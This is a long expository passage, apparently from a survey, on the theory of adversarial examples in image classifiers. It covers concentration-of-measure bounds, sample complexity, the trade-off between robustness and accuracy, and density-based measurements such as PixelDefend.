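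Every point on the inner sphere has the same probability density, so these adversarial examples were no rarer than the inputs next to them. This is a counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples must lie off the data manifold or in its sparse regions. However, it is artificial, and the density of natural images is far from uniform.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients. It classifies every point correctly if and only if all the coefficients are between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, at least 325 coefficients were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was no higher than about 10⁻¹¹. For a random point, the effects of coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out, but an attacker can move the point towards the directions where the coefficients are wrong. When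 trained on an unlimited supply of fresh points, the same network learned to classify every point correctly, so it had no adversarial examples.

Training can move a network away from a perfect solution even as its average performance improves. When one network started with perfect coefficients and went through ordinary training, its average loss on test points fell, but its worst-case loss rose sharply and adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps.

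"Adversarial Spheres" proves that the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where μ is the error rate, n is the dimension and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Networks of three designs, trained on between 1,000 points and an unlimited number, all came close to this limit. For an error rate of one in 10 million, the formula gives about 0.23, not far above the 0.18 measured in the first network. The networks were therefore about as robust as their error rates allowed, and only making fewer errors would have made them much more robust.

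Errors are not inherent to the spheres task, since *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that gives a near-perfect robust classifier from a modest number of points. Two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart, so the method can use a new point's distances to the training points to identify its sphere. The networks' errors came from how they learned, although the geometry explains why a few errors do so much damage.

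### Theorems for other distributions

Mahloujifar and colleagues extended the argument to every concentrated distribution, in two steps. If the error rate is larger than α(b₁), then more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. Otherwise, the inputs farther than b₁ from any error would have a probability of at least one half, and expanding that set by b₁ would reach an error, which is a contradiction. Expanding the set of inputs within b₁ of an error by a further b₂ then leaves at most α(b₂) of inputs outside. In the Gaussian case with 1% errors, both distances are about 2.33, which gives the 4.65 in the table.

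In one of their examples, inputs consist of n independent parts and the attacker may replace some of them completely, but never needs to replace more than on the order of √n. With 3,072 independent values and an error rate of 1%, the inequality they use implies that changing at most 128 values is enough to cause an error on half of all inputs, and changing at most 169 is enough for 99%. These numbers do not apply to photographs, where neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

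Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, assumes that the inputs of each class satisfy Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality, a condition that limits how spread out a distribution's probability can be in relation to its noise level σ. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres satisfy it, and so do many smooth distortions of them. If the classifier's error rate on a class is μ, robustness collapses once the budget passes

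σ √(2 ln(1/μ)).

For a 1% error rate, the critical change is about 3σ. The attacker can stay on the data manifold, as in the spheres experiment. If the inputs instead fill a flat p-dimensional space and the attacker may change every coordinate slightly, the critical change per coordinate is √p times smaller, or about 0.055σ for p = 3,072.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, drop the requirement that the classifier make mistakes. They treat an image as a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and assume that the density of a class never exceeds some number U. Consider any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. With probability at least

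1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

a random image of that class is either misclassified already or within ε of an image with a different label. (The exponent here includes a later correction to the published formula.) If the class fills the cube evenly, U is 1, and more than 99% of its images are within distance 1 of another label. The diagonal of a cube with 3,072 dimensions is 55.

The result depends heavily on U. Suppose the images of a class are spread evenly over half of the brightness range at every pixel. The class then occupies a fraction 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the cube, so U is 2³⁰⁷², and the formula gives a positive probability only when ε is above about 26, nearly half the cube's diagonal. Real images are much more restricted than this, so their U is even larger.

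Shafahi and colleagues doubt that dimension is the cause. Like Tanay and Griffin, they enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that this leaves the unavoidable vulnerability unchanged, because the perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier and the image itself both become b times longer. Networks with ordinary training were still more vulnerable on the larger digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to weak training. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values. The CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training, probably because photographs vary in more ways than digits and so fill more of the space.

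### Error rates under random noise

These theorems need a known distribution, and nobody knows the distribution of photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by adding Gaussian noise to real images. The noisy copies of any one photograph follow a Gaussian distribution exactly, whatever distribution the photograph came from, so the isoperimetric inequality applies to them.

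If a linear classifier mislabels a fraction μ of the copies of an image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the nearest error is −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the clean image, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, this distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times farther. The same gap between random noise and adversarial perturbations follows from Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument.

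Neural networks do not have flat decision boundaries, so Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with measurements. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used PGD to estimate the distance to the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images fell close to the linear prediction. For one ImageNet photograph, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula put the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack that could target any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so the half-space model of a single class does not account for all nearby errors.

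Training on noisy images moderately improved adversarial robustness, and adversarial training reduced errors under noise. Several defences that had only hidden the gradient from attackers did not improve accuracy under noise. One exception was an adversarially trained MNIST network, which became more robust to small perturbations without getting better on noisy digits. The theorem allows this because it limits the distance to an error only from a typical noisy copy, not from the clean image.

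Ford and colleagues' results shift the question from errors on natural inputs to errors on noisy ones. Natural photographs rarely contain such noise, so these errors lie in a region that the data distribution hardly covers. Training on noisy images did not remove them, however. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy copies reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network on clean ones.

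### Memorised wrong labels

Fitting mislabelled training examples would produce something like the isolated pockets of error that Szegedy and colleagues imagined. Neural networks often fit every training example, including those with wrong labels, and still do well on test data, which researchers call benign overfitting. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) argues that it is not benign for robustness, because even if a classifier is wrong only at the mislabelled training points, every input near one of them has an adversarial example.

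Their theorem gives conditions under which this affects most inputs. Suppose that k balls of radius ρ together have probability c₁, that each has probability at least c₂/k, and that all inputs in a ball have the same correct label. Someone then flips each training label with probability η. If the number of training examples m satisfies

m ≥ (k / (η c₂)) · ln(k / δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the training data perfectly has an adversarial risk of at least c₁ at budget 2ρ. The proof is short. With this many examples, every ball probably contains a mislabelled one, and no two points in a ball are more than 2ρ apart. The design of the classifier makes no difference.

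At small budgets, this matters only with a lot of data. For a training set of 50,000 images, like CIFAR-10, with 1% wrong labels and balls that cover the whole distribution evenly, the theorem with δ = 5% applies to at most 69 balls. So few small balls are unlikely to contain most photographs of ten kinds of object. Sanyal and colleagues agree that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised noise alone can explain.

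In experiments on a simplified version of MNIST and on the full dataset, adversarial error rose with the share of wrong labels when networks fitted the training set perfectly. The original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets also contain mislabelled images. Models trained with adversarial training, or with the related method TRADES, failed to fit at least some of these images. They also failed to fit some atypical but correctly labelled images, such as a rare kind of dog, which partly explains their lower standard accuracy. Removing the wrong labels was not enough to make ordinary networks robust.

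Later work supports the mechanism but qualifies its importance. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that fitting noise can make the adversarial risk explode even when the true function is robust. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens Sanyal and colleagues' theorem, but in its experiments human labelling mistakes did less harm than random ones at the same rate.

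A region with probability p receives about mηp mislabelled examples, so these tend to appear first among common kinds of input. If memorising their labels caused most adversarial examples, the most vulnerable inputs would be in densely sampled regions, the opposite of what the low-density explanation predicts.

### Data in small, well-separated regions

Real images may not satisfy the theorems' assumptions. If each class occupies a tiny part of the space, far from the other classes, a classifier could place its boundaries in the empty space between them and be both accurate and robust. Sanyal and colleagues cite evidence from Yang and colleagues that the classes of standard image datasets are well separated.

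Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) made this objection precise. They call a class localised if nearly all of its probability lies in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, and that one does exist if the classes are localised and far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested whether photographs meet the localisation condition.

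Researchers used three sets of images: vegetable seeds in 15 classes, food in 30 classes, and pictures from ten AI image generators, labelled by generator. For each class they drew the smallest box around the images, with its sides along the principal components, the directions in which the images vary. They then computed λ, which is minus the logarithm of the box's volume, divided by the number of dimensions. A positive λ means that the class occupies an exponentially small part of the cube of possible images. When the resolution increased from 32 × 32 to 96 × 96 pixels, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for the seeds, from 0.82 to 2.27 for food, and from 1.28 to 2.70 for the generated pictures.

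Such values make the bound of Shafahi and colleagues useless. With λ = 0.80, it gives no guarantee unless the attacker can change pixel values by about half of the full brightness range. The estimates of λ are rough, because the researchers needed at least 30,000 images per class and produced them by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering a much smaller number of originals. This may make the classes look smaller than they are. But the estimates would have to be thousands of times too large for the bound to apply to the tiny perturbations that fool networks in practice.

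### Image resolution and vulnerability

The same study tested whether larger images are easier to attack. Earlier work had usually compared small images of digits with large photographs, which differ in much more than size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank the same high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on each side. At each size they trained four network designs using ordinary training, adversarial training, and two defences that clean the image before classifying it, which gave 192 networks in total. For each network they used PGD to find the smallest perturbation that changed the label, and recorded the perturbation size needed to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

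The table gives results for the most robust network at each size. The change per value is the root mean square on the scale from 0 to 255, and the total distance is the ℓ₂ norm with pixel values between 0 and 1. Both are calculated from the study's reported mean squared errors.

| Images | Change per value, 64 × 64 | Change per value, 400 × 400 | Total distance, 64 × 64 | Total distance, 400 × 400 |
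|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

In all three datasets, the larger images needed a much smaller change per value, but the perturbations became 1.3 to 2.6 times longer in total distance. This growth falls between two simple cases. If the extra pixels had only duplicated the old ones, as in the enlarged digits, the total distance would have grown 6.25 times and the change per value would have stayed the same. If the images had filled the cube evenly, the total distance would have stayed roughly constant.

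Vulnerability grows with resolution even though the best-known theorem that predicts this does not apply. The researchers leave open whether the cause is geometry, the distribution of real images or the design of neural networks. Their method cannot separate these causes because it measures only trained networks, which does not show what the best possible classifier could do.

### How much robustness image datasets allow

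Gilmer and colleagues estimated the best possible robustness for MNIST. Handwritten digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so a half-space at the far end of a long direction can be a long way from most digits. They built one that contains 1% of digits and is an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to its nearest error was only 1.3. Nobody knows how to train a classifier that makes its errors only in that half-space, but its existence means that MNIST classifiers with a 1% error rate need not be as fragile as they are.

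They also built a half-space along a direction in which digits hardly vary. It contained about 0.01% of digits, and the average distance from a digit to it was 0.084. This error set is 100 times rarer than the other but nearly 80 times closer to the data, so on MNIST the position of the errors matters far more than their total probability. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries are also vulnerable because they lie close to the data.

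Other researchers, including Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and David Evans, have since estimated the concentration functions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 from samples. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that these estimates cover only small images and do not show how the limit on robustness changes with resolution. Shafahi and colleagues suspected in 2018 that adversarially trained MNIST networks were already near this limit, because their robustness fell suddenly at a critical perturbation budget, as the theory predicts.

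On CIFAR-10, the limit on robust accuracy is well above zero. The leading defended network on RobustBench makes slightly more mistakes on unmodified images than the ordinary network, yet it keeps most of its accuracy at a budget of 8, where the ordinary network keeps none. A small error rate on natural photographs therefore does not by itself make a network vulnerable at this budget. Concentration of measure may still limit how much further robust accuracy can rise, but it cannot explain why ordinary training produces no robust accuracy at this budget.

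## How much data robustness needs and whether it costs accuracy

Defended networks show that much more robustness is possible on photographs than ordinary training produces. Part of the shortfall may come from the amount of data, since a training set can contain enough information for accuracy but too little for robustness. Schmidt and colleagues examined this in a setting simple enough to work out how many examples accuracy and robustness each require.

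### Two Gaussian classes

In their model, an input is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Inputs with label +1 are normally distributed around a centre θ, and inputs with label −1 around −θ, with independent noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The learner does not know θ. The length of θ is √d, so its typical coordinate has size 1, while σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). For d = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, d^(1/4) is about 7.4. The noise in one coordinate can therefore be several times larger than the signal, so predicting the label reliably requires combining many coordinates.

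One labelled example is enough for high accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get w = yx, a very noisy estimate of θ, and labels a new input by the sign of its dot product with w. On average, each coordinate adds 1 to the dot product in the correct direction, so the signal totals d. The noise terms have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving about σ²√d. If σ is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4), the signal is several times larger than the noise, and the error rate is at most 1% with high probability.

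An attacker who may change each coordinate by ε lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about linear classifiers. The noise in w does not cancel in this sum, because the attacker can exploit every coordinate of w, whatever its sign. Suppose that σ = 4, ε = 0.5 and every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1. An input scores 3,072 on average, with a standard deviation of about 900, but ‖w‖₁ is about 10,100, so the attack lowers the score by about 5,050. Averaging yx over several examples shrinks the noise in w and with it the attacker's advantage:

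| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 2% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | about 74% |
| 8 | over 99.99% | about 99% |
| 16 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A classifier that used the true θ would be almost perfectly robust at this perturbation budget, so robustness is possible on this distribution. The learner with one example is not robust because its estimate of θ is too rough.

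Schmidt and colleagues proved that the averaging method reaches a robust error of at most 1% with on the order of ε²√d examples, for budgets up to 1/4. They also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better than guessing with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples. So few examples determine only an estimate z of the centre whose coordinates are all smaller than ε, so the attacker can subtract z from the inputs of one class and add it to those of the other. Knowing only those examples, no one can then tell the two classes apart, and any rule gets half of the attacked inputs wrong. The same perturbation works on every input of a class and against every model trained on that data, which is another possible reason that adversarial examples transfer.

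For d = 3,072, √d is about 55 and √d / log d is about 7. The theorems leave the constants open, so we can't tell from these figures how many more photographs a robust network needs. The theorems do show that, in this model, accuracy takes a fixed number of examples, while the number needed for robustness doubles whenever d quadruples.

Training examples are scarce in this model, but the attacked inputs have ordinary density under the data distribution. With the values above, the attack lowers the natural logarithm of an input's density by about 24 on average, which is again less than one standard deviation of the log density among ordinary inputs.

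### Binary inputs

Schmidt and colleagues then changed the distribution so that each coordinate can only be +1 or −1. Each coordinate matches the pattern of its class with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is small. One example is again enough for 99% accuracy if τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4) (about 0.13 for d = 3,072, before multiplying by the constant). Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, and none can be robust to a budget much larger than τ.

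A slightly nonlinear classifier avoids the problem by rounding every coordinate to +1 if it is at least 0 and to −1 otherwise, then applying the rule learned from one example. An attacker with a budget below 1 cannot push a coordinate across zero, so rounding restores the original input. This classifier therefore needs no more data to be robust than to be accurate.

The difference comes from where the perturbed inputs fall. In the binary model, every small perturbation produces an input that the distribution never generates, and one fixed rule classifies all of these inputs correctly. In the Gaussian model, a perturbed input looks like any other input, so only a better estimate of the centre helps. Inputs with zero probability can therefore be easy to classify robustly if the learner's rule suits the data.

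MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, much like the data in the binary model. When Schmidt and colleagues added a rounding layer to an MNIST network, the network needed significantly fewer training images to become robust. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, the layer alone gave nearly the best robustness known at the time. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colours vary continuously.

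### Enough examples to be right, too few to be robust

Suppose that each of Feldman's groups of similar images behaved like a separate copy of the Gaussian problem above. A group with a single training example would then have a standard accuracy above 99.9% but a robust accuracy of about 2%, while a group with 16 examples would score almost 100% on both. Rare groups, which occupy thinly sampled regions, would therefore be easier to attack than common ones, even if the model made no errors on their unperturbed images.

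Giving such a group more weight would not help, because counting its only example ten times makes w ten times longer but leaves the sign of every score the same. New examples would help, even without labels. The rule learned from one example labels over 99.9% of new inputs correctly, so the learner can label them itself and average them. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for the Gaussian model, in which a number of unlabelled inputs on the order of √d closes the gap between standard and robust learning.

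Real networks show part of this pattern. Schmidt and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially until it classified every training image correctly even under attack. On test images, it had about 87% standard accuracy but 47% robust accuracy. On SVHN, a large set of photographed house numbers, standard accuracy also levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy.

A shortage of data cannot fully explain poor adversarial robustness. An ordinarily trained network has almost no robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but adversarial training on the same 50,000 images raises it to 47%. The images therefore contain information about robustness that ordinary training does not use. A shortage of data may still explain why adversarial training reaches only 47%.

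### A distribution in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Adversarial training lowered the standard accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network by about 8 percentage points. Researchers disagree about whether such a loss is inevitable. Wang and colleagues still described the loss as a problem for adversarial training in 2026, although the best defended networks now lose much less accuracy.

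Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into the natural error, the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack, and the boundary error, the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of an input it gets wrong. The natural and boundary errors are 5.22% and 94.78% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, and 6.32% and 19.97% for the leading defended network. The two parts add up to the robust error by definition, which implies no conflict between them, since both could be zero. A conflict arises only if reducing one part forces the other up.

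In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a distribution where this happens. The label y is again +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is tiny. For d = 3,072, let η = 3/√d ≈ 0.054.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their average has a mean of 0.054y and a standard deviation of 0.018. Its sign is wrong only when noise pushes it more than three standard deviations towards the wrong label, so a classifier that uses this average is about 99.9% accurate. If an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η ≈ 0.108, they can shift the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The average then usually has the wrong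 sign, and its accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The classifier that uses only the strong feature stays 95% accurate, because a change of 0.108 is too small to turn +1 into −1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with standard accuracy 1 − δ on this data has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so no classifier can do well on both measures. With 99% standard accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%, and with 96% it is at most 76%. The strong feature is misleading in 5% of inputs. To score much above 95%, a classifier has to get most of these right, so it must follow the weak features whenever they disagree with the strong one. But an attacked input whose strong feature is correct looks exactly like one of these rare inputs with the opposite label, so a classifier that is right on the rare inputs must be wrong on the attacked ones.

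The uncommon inputs create the conflict, and extra data doesn't remove it, because even the most accurate possible classifier is vulnerable. People still recognise an adversarial photograph, but the attacker in this example turns an input into a typical member of the other class (apart from the strong feature), so any observer would be fooled. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because models use fragile patterns that people ignore.

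### Are image classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that accuracy and robustness do not conflict for photographs, because images of different classes are far enough apart. For each image in four datasets, they found the closest training image with a different label, measuring distance in the ℓ∞ norm with pixel values between 0 and 1.

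| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance within the training set | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the two closest images with different labels still differ by 54 brightness steps at some pixel, while the usual attacker can change each pixel by up to 8. The SVHN figures leave out three duplicate or very noisy images, and Restricted ImageNet has a few similar exceptions.

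If every possible member of one class is at least 2r from every possible member of the others, an accurate and robust classifier exists. It assigns each input to the class with the closest possible member. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from every other class. The label stays correct, so standard and robust accuracy are both 100%. With the CIFAR-10 distance, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual attack budget.

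The theorem concerns all possible images, while the table covers only the images in a dataset, and in high dimensions this makes a big difference. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution with d = 3,072, the closest pair with different labels would be about 3.8 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, 35 times the attacker's budget, because at least one of the 3,072 noisy features nearly always differs a lot. That sample would pass the test easily, yet no classifier for the distribution is both accurate and robust. Some function labels the sample robustly and without error, but it fails on new draws.

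Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible together on the full distribution. They argue that nearly identical images from different classes must at least be too rare to appear in the test sets. In response to Tsipras and colleagues, they point out that the constructed classes overlap and that the proof needs a perturbation budget of at least 2η, while the usual budgets are well below the distances in the table. The overlap is a real difference if classes of photographs do not overlap, but the measured distances cannot establish that they don't.

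Their training experiments are stronger evidence that the models fail to generalise. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 99.8% of training images and 83.5% of test images correctly. Under a 10-step PGD attack, those figures fell to about 93% and 43.5%, so much of the network's robustness on training images did not carry over to test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, raised the robust accuracy of a network trained with TRADES, Zhang and colleagues' defence, from 48.6% to 52.3%. Standard accuracy went from 84.5% to 84.7%, so at least part of the shortfall in robustness comes from the training method.

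### Costs that come from finite data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, accept that a model can be both perfectly accurate and robust, since people recognise both the original and the altered photograph. They show that robust training can still raise the error on unmodified inputs when data are limited, even if every added example is labelled correctly.

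Their simplest example predicts a number by multiplying three input values by three weights and adding the results. The true weights are (1, 0, θ₃). The only training input is (0, 0, 1), which determines θ₃ but not the other two weights. The learner picks the weights with the smallest total square that fit the data, so it sets those two to 0. Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct answer, 1, changes the learned weights to (0.5, 0.5, θ₃). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is farther away. If the first two input values are uncorrelated in new data, with average squares of 1 and 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75.

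A second example is closer to adversarial training. The true function is a staircase, and most inputs come from a few of its steps. Fitting the smoothest curve through a handful of points gives a straight line, which is close to the staircase everywhere. Robustness requires the curve to stay flat around each training point. This gives it the right local shape where data are common, but makes it bend away from the staircase at the sparsely sampled ends, so the added error is on rare inputs.

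With enough data, the learner would recover the staircase and lose no standard accuracy. In Raghunathan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training reduced standard accuracy by less as the training set grew. They also proved that robust self-training eliminates this reduction in linear regression. The procedure trains an ordinary model, uses it to label many unlabelled inputs, and trains a robust model on all the data. The proof assumes an unlimited supply of unlabelled inputs, but unlabelled photographs also raised both standard and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

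Tsipras and colleagues had observed the opposite trend. Adversarial training improved standard accuracy when they used few MNIST images, and reduced it only as the training set grew. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) shows that both trends can occur. It again uses two Gaussian classes, but measures the gap in average loss between the standard and the robust classifier, where the loss is the negative of the score.

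In this setting the best standard classifier gives each feature the largest permitted weight, with the sign of that feature's average in the training sample. The best robust classifier does the same only if the size of the average is larger than ε, and otherwise ignores the feature because the attacker could cancel or reverse its contribution. Suppose a feature has a true mean of μ and noise of 2μ, and the attacker's budget ε is μ/2. The average extra loss of the robust classifier, as a percentage of the loss from always ignoring the feature, is about 1% with one training example, 6% with four, 11% with 16, 6% with 36 and 2% with 64. The gap grows at first because extra data helps the standard classifier get the sign right while the robust classifier still often discards the feature. With more data, the sample average settles above ε and both classifiers use the feature.

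If ε is larger than μ, the average settles below ε and the robust classifier never learns to use the feature. The gap then grows with every added example. Chen and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally, and that when ε is just below μ, the gap's initial rise can last for an arbitrarily large number of examples. They measure the gap in an unusual loss, not in accuracy, so we can't infer from its size how many test images a robust network gets wrong.

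The disagreement about the trade-off is partly about the size of the attack budget ε relative to the useful signal. Tsipras and colleagues' attacker can change each weak feature by twice its mean, so a robust classifier must give up those features no matter how much data it has. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, the budgets are at most a quarter of the typical mean, and enough data makes a classifier both accurate and robust. The theorems so far leave open the empirical question of whether photographs contain many predictive patterns weaker than the usual budget.

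### How far adversarial training moves the boundary

A theorem in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) limits how much accuracy robustness sacrifices with unlimited data, measured by the distance between decision regions. The theorem covers two classes and allows any decision rule. It compares the rule with the lowest adversarial risk at budget ε to the Bayes classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the higher density there and so has the lowest possible standard risk. In any bounded part of the space, the two decision regions differ by a distance of at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the optimal boundary is smooth enough.

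A one-dimensional case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose that the densities of the two classes are equal at 0, and that to the right of 0 the density of class 1 rises at rate a while that of class 0 falls at rate b. The Bayes boundary is at 0. The adversarially optimal boundary t balances the two classes' losses, so the density of class 1 at t + ε equals that of class 0 at t − ε. Solving this gives

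t = ε(b − a) / (a + b).

If a and b are both positive, the boundary moves by less than ε. If they are equal, it doesn't move at all.

The sum a + b is the rate at which the difference between the densities grows with distance from the boundary. Morris and colleagues assume that the densities are non-degenerate, meaning that this rate stays above some positive number and the total density is positive everywhere. Without this assumption, the boundary could move a long way. For example, if both densities fall to the right, with b = 1.1 and a = −0.9, the formula gives t = 10ε.

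When the gap between two classes contains no data, every boundary within it has the same standard risk, so there is no single optimal boundary to stay close to. The theorem therefore does not cover the well-separated classes that Yang and colleagues describe, or the empty regions where errors occur according to the low-density explanation. For these cases, Morris and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, as ε shrinks to zero, adversarial training selects the shortest of the equally accurate boundaries.

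The new limits are much tighter than an earlier one by two of the same researchers, which was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)). For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.031, that is 0.999, so it hardly limits anything. However, the constant in the new limit for smooth boundaries still typically grows in proportion to d. A small movement of the boundary can also change many labels if a lot of data lie near it.

Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training sets, which assumes that both densities stay above a fixed positive level throughout a bounded region. It requires at least on the order of (1/ε)^(3d/2) examples, enough to sample every tiny ball in the region. For CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget, that number has more than 6,900 digits. The finite version therefore gives no guarantee for real image classifiers, though they may need far fewer examples than the proof requires.

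### Ignoring a small share of perturbations

Both the extra data and the lost accuracy come from requiring correct labels under every permitted perturbation. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, relax this requirement. They count a model as failing on an input x with label y only if

P[ h(x + δ) ≠ y ] > ρ,

where h(x + δ) is the model's label for the perturbed input, δ is a random perturbation from the ball of radius ε, and ρ is a small tolerance such as 1%. Letting ρ shrink to 0 brings back something very close to the worst case.

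For two Gaussian classes with an ℓ₂ budget, the best linear classifier under this definition provably has almost the same error as the Bayes classifier. As the dimension d grows, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d for every ρ above 0, but not at ρ = 0. This is because a random perturbation in high dimension is nearly at right angles to any direction chosen in advance. In a 3,072-dimensional ball of radius ε, only 1% of points lie more than about 0.042ε from the centre in that direction, so ignoring 1% of the perturbations cuts the largest harmful push from ε to about 4% of ε.

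Tolerating some failures can also reduce the number of training examples needed. For any ρ₀ below one half, Robey and colleagues construct a learning problem in which worst-case robustness needs a number of examples proportional to log₂(1/ρ₀), while a tolerance between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀ needs only a constant number, as ordinary learning does. If ρ₀ is one in a million, the logarithm is about 20. The result holds for specially constructed problems and does not guarantee a similar reduction on photographs.

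Their training method draws random perturbations of each image and reduces the average loss over the worst share ρ of them. They compared it with ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Images with the correct label under at least 99% of random perturbations | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
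| Adversarial | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistic, Robey and colleagues | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Probabilistic training keeps nearly all of the standard accuracy and makes the network much more reliable under random perturbations. It is no better than ordinary training against PGD, because the attack searches for the perturbations that the definition of probabilistic robustness leaves out. In further runs, lowering ρ improved accuracy under attack but reduced standard accuracy.

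The perturbations that fool these networks thus take up a very small share of the ball around most images. Even the ordinary network labels 79% of the images correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations, although PGD fools it on nearly all of the images. Taking up a small share of the ball is different from having low density under the data distribution, because the uniform distribution over the ball does not reflect which altered images are likely to occur.

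## Measurements of whether adversarial examples lie in low-density regions

Researchers need an estimate of the data distribution to test whether altered images are rare under it. Generative models learn to produce new images like the ones in their training set, and some also calculate how probable an image is, which provides such an estimate. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) used one of these models to test the low-density explanation directly.

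### PixelDefend

Their model, a PixelCNN, processes an image one colour value at a time, using the earlier values to assign a probability to each of the 256 possibilities for the next. The probability of the whole image is the product of the probabilities assigned to the values that actually occur. These products are extremely small, so researchers report bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the image's probability, divided by the number of colour values. A lower figure means a more probable image. CIFAR-10 test images averaged about 3.0, which for 3,072 values corresponds to a probability of about 2⁻⁹²¹⁶.

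Song and colleagues trained the PixelCNN only on unmodified CIFAR-10 images. They then attacked a network with 92% standard accuracy, using four methods and a budget of 8. For each attacked image, they calculated the share of training images to which the PixelCNN assigned an equal or lower probability. For images from the training distribution, this share should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and for ordinary test images it nearly was. The attacked images had systematically lower probabilities, most clearly when the attack made larger changes. Song and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples lie mainly in low-probability regions, and that classifiers fail there because the training data contains too few examples from those regions.

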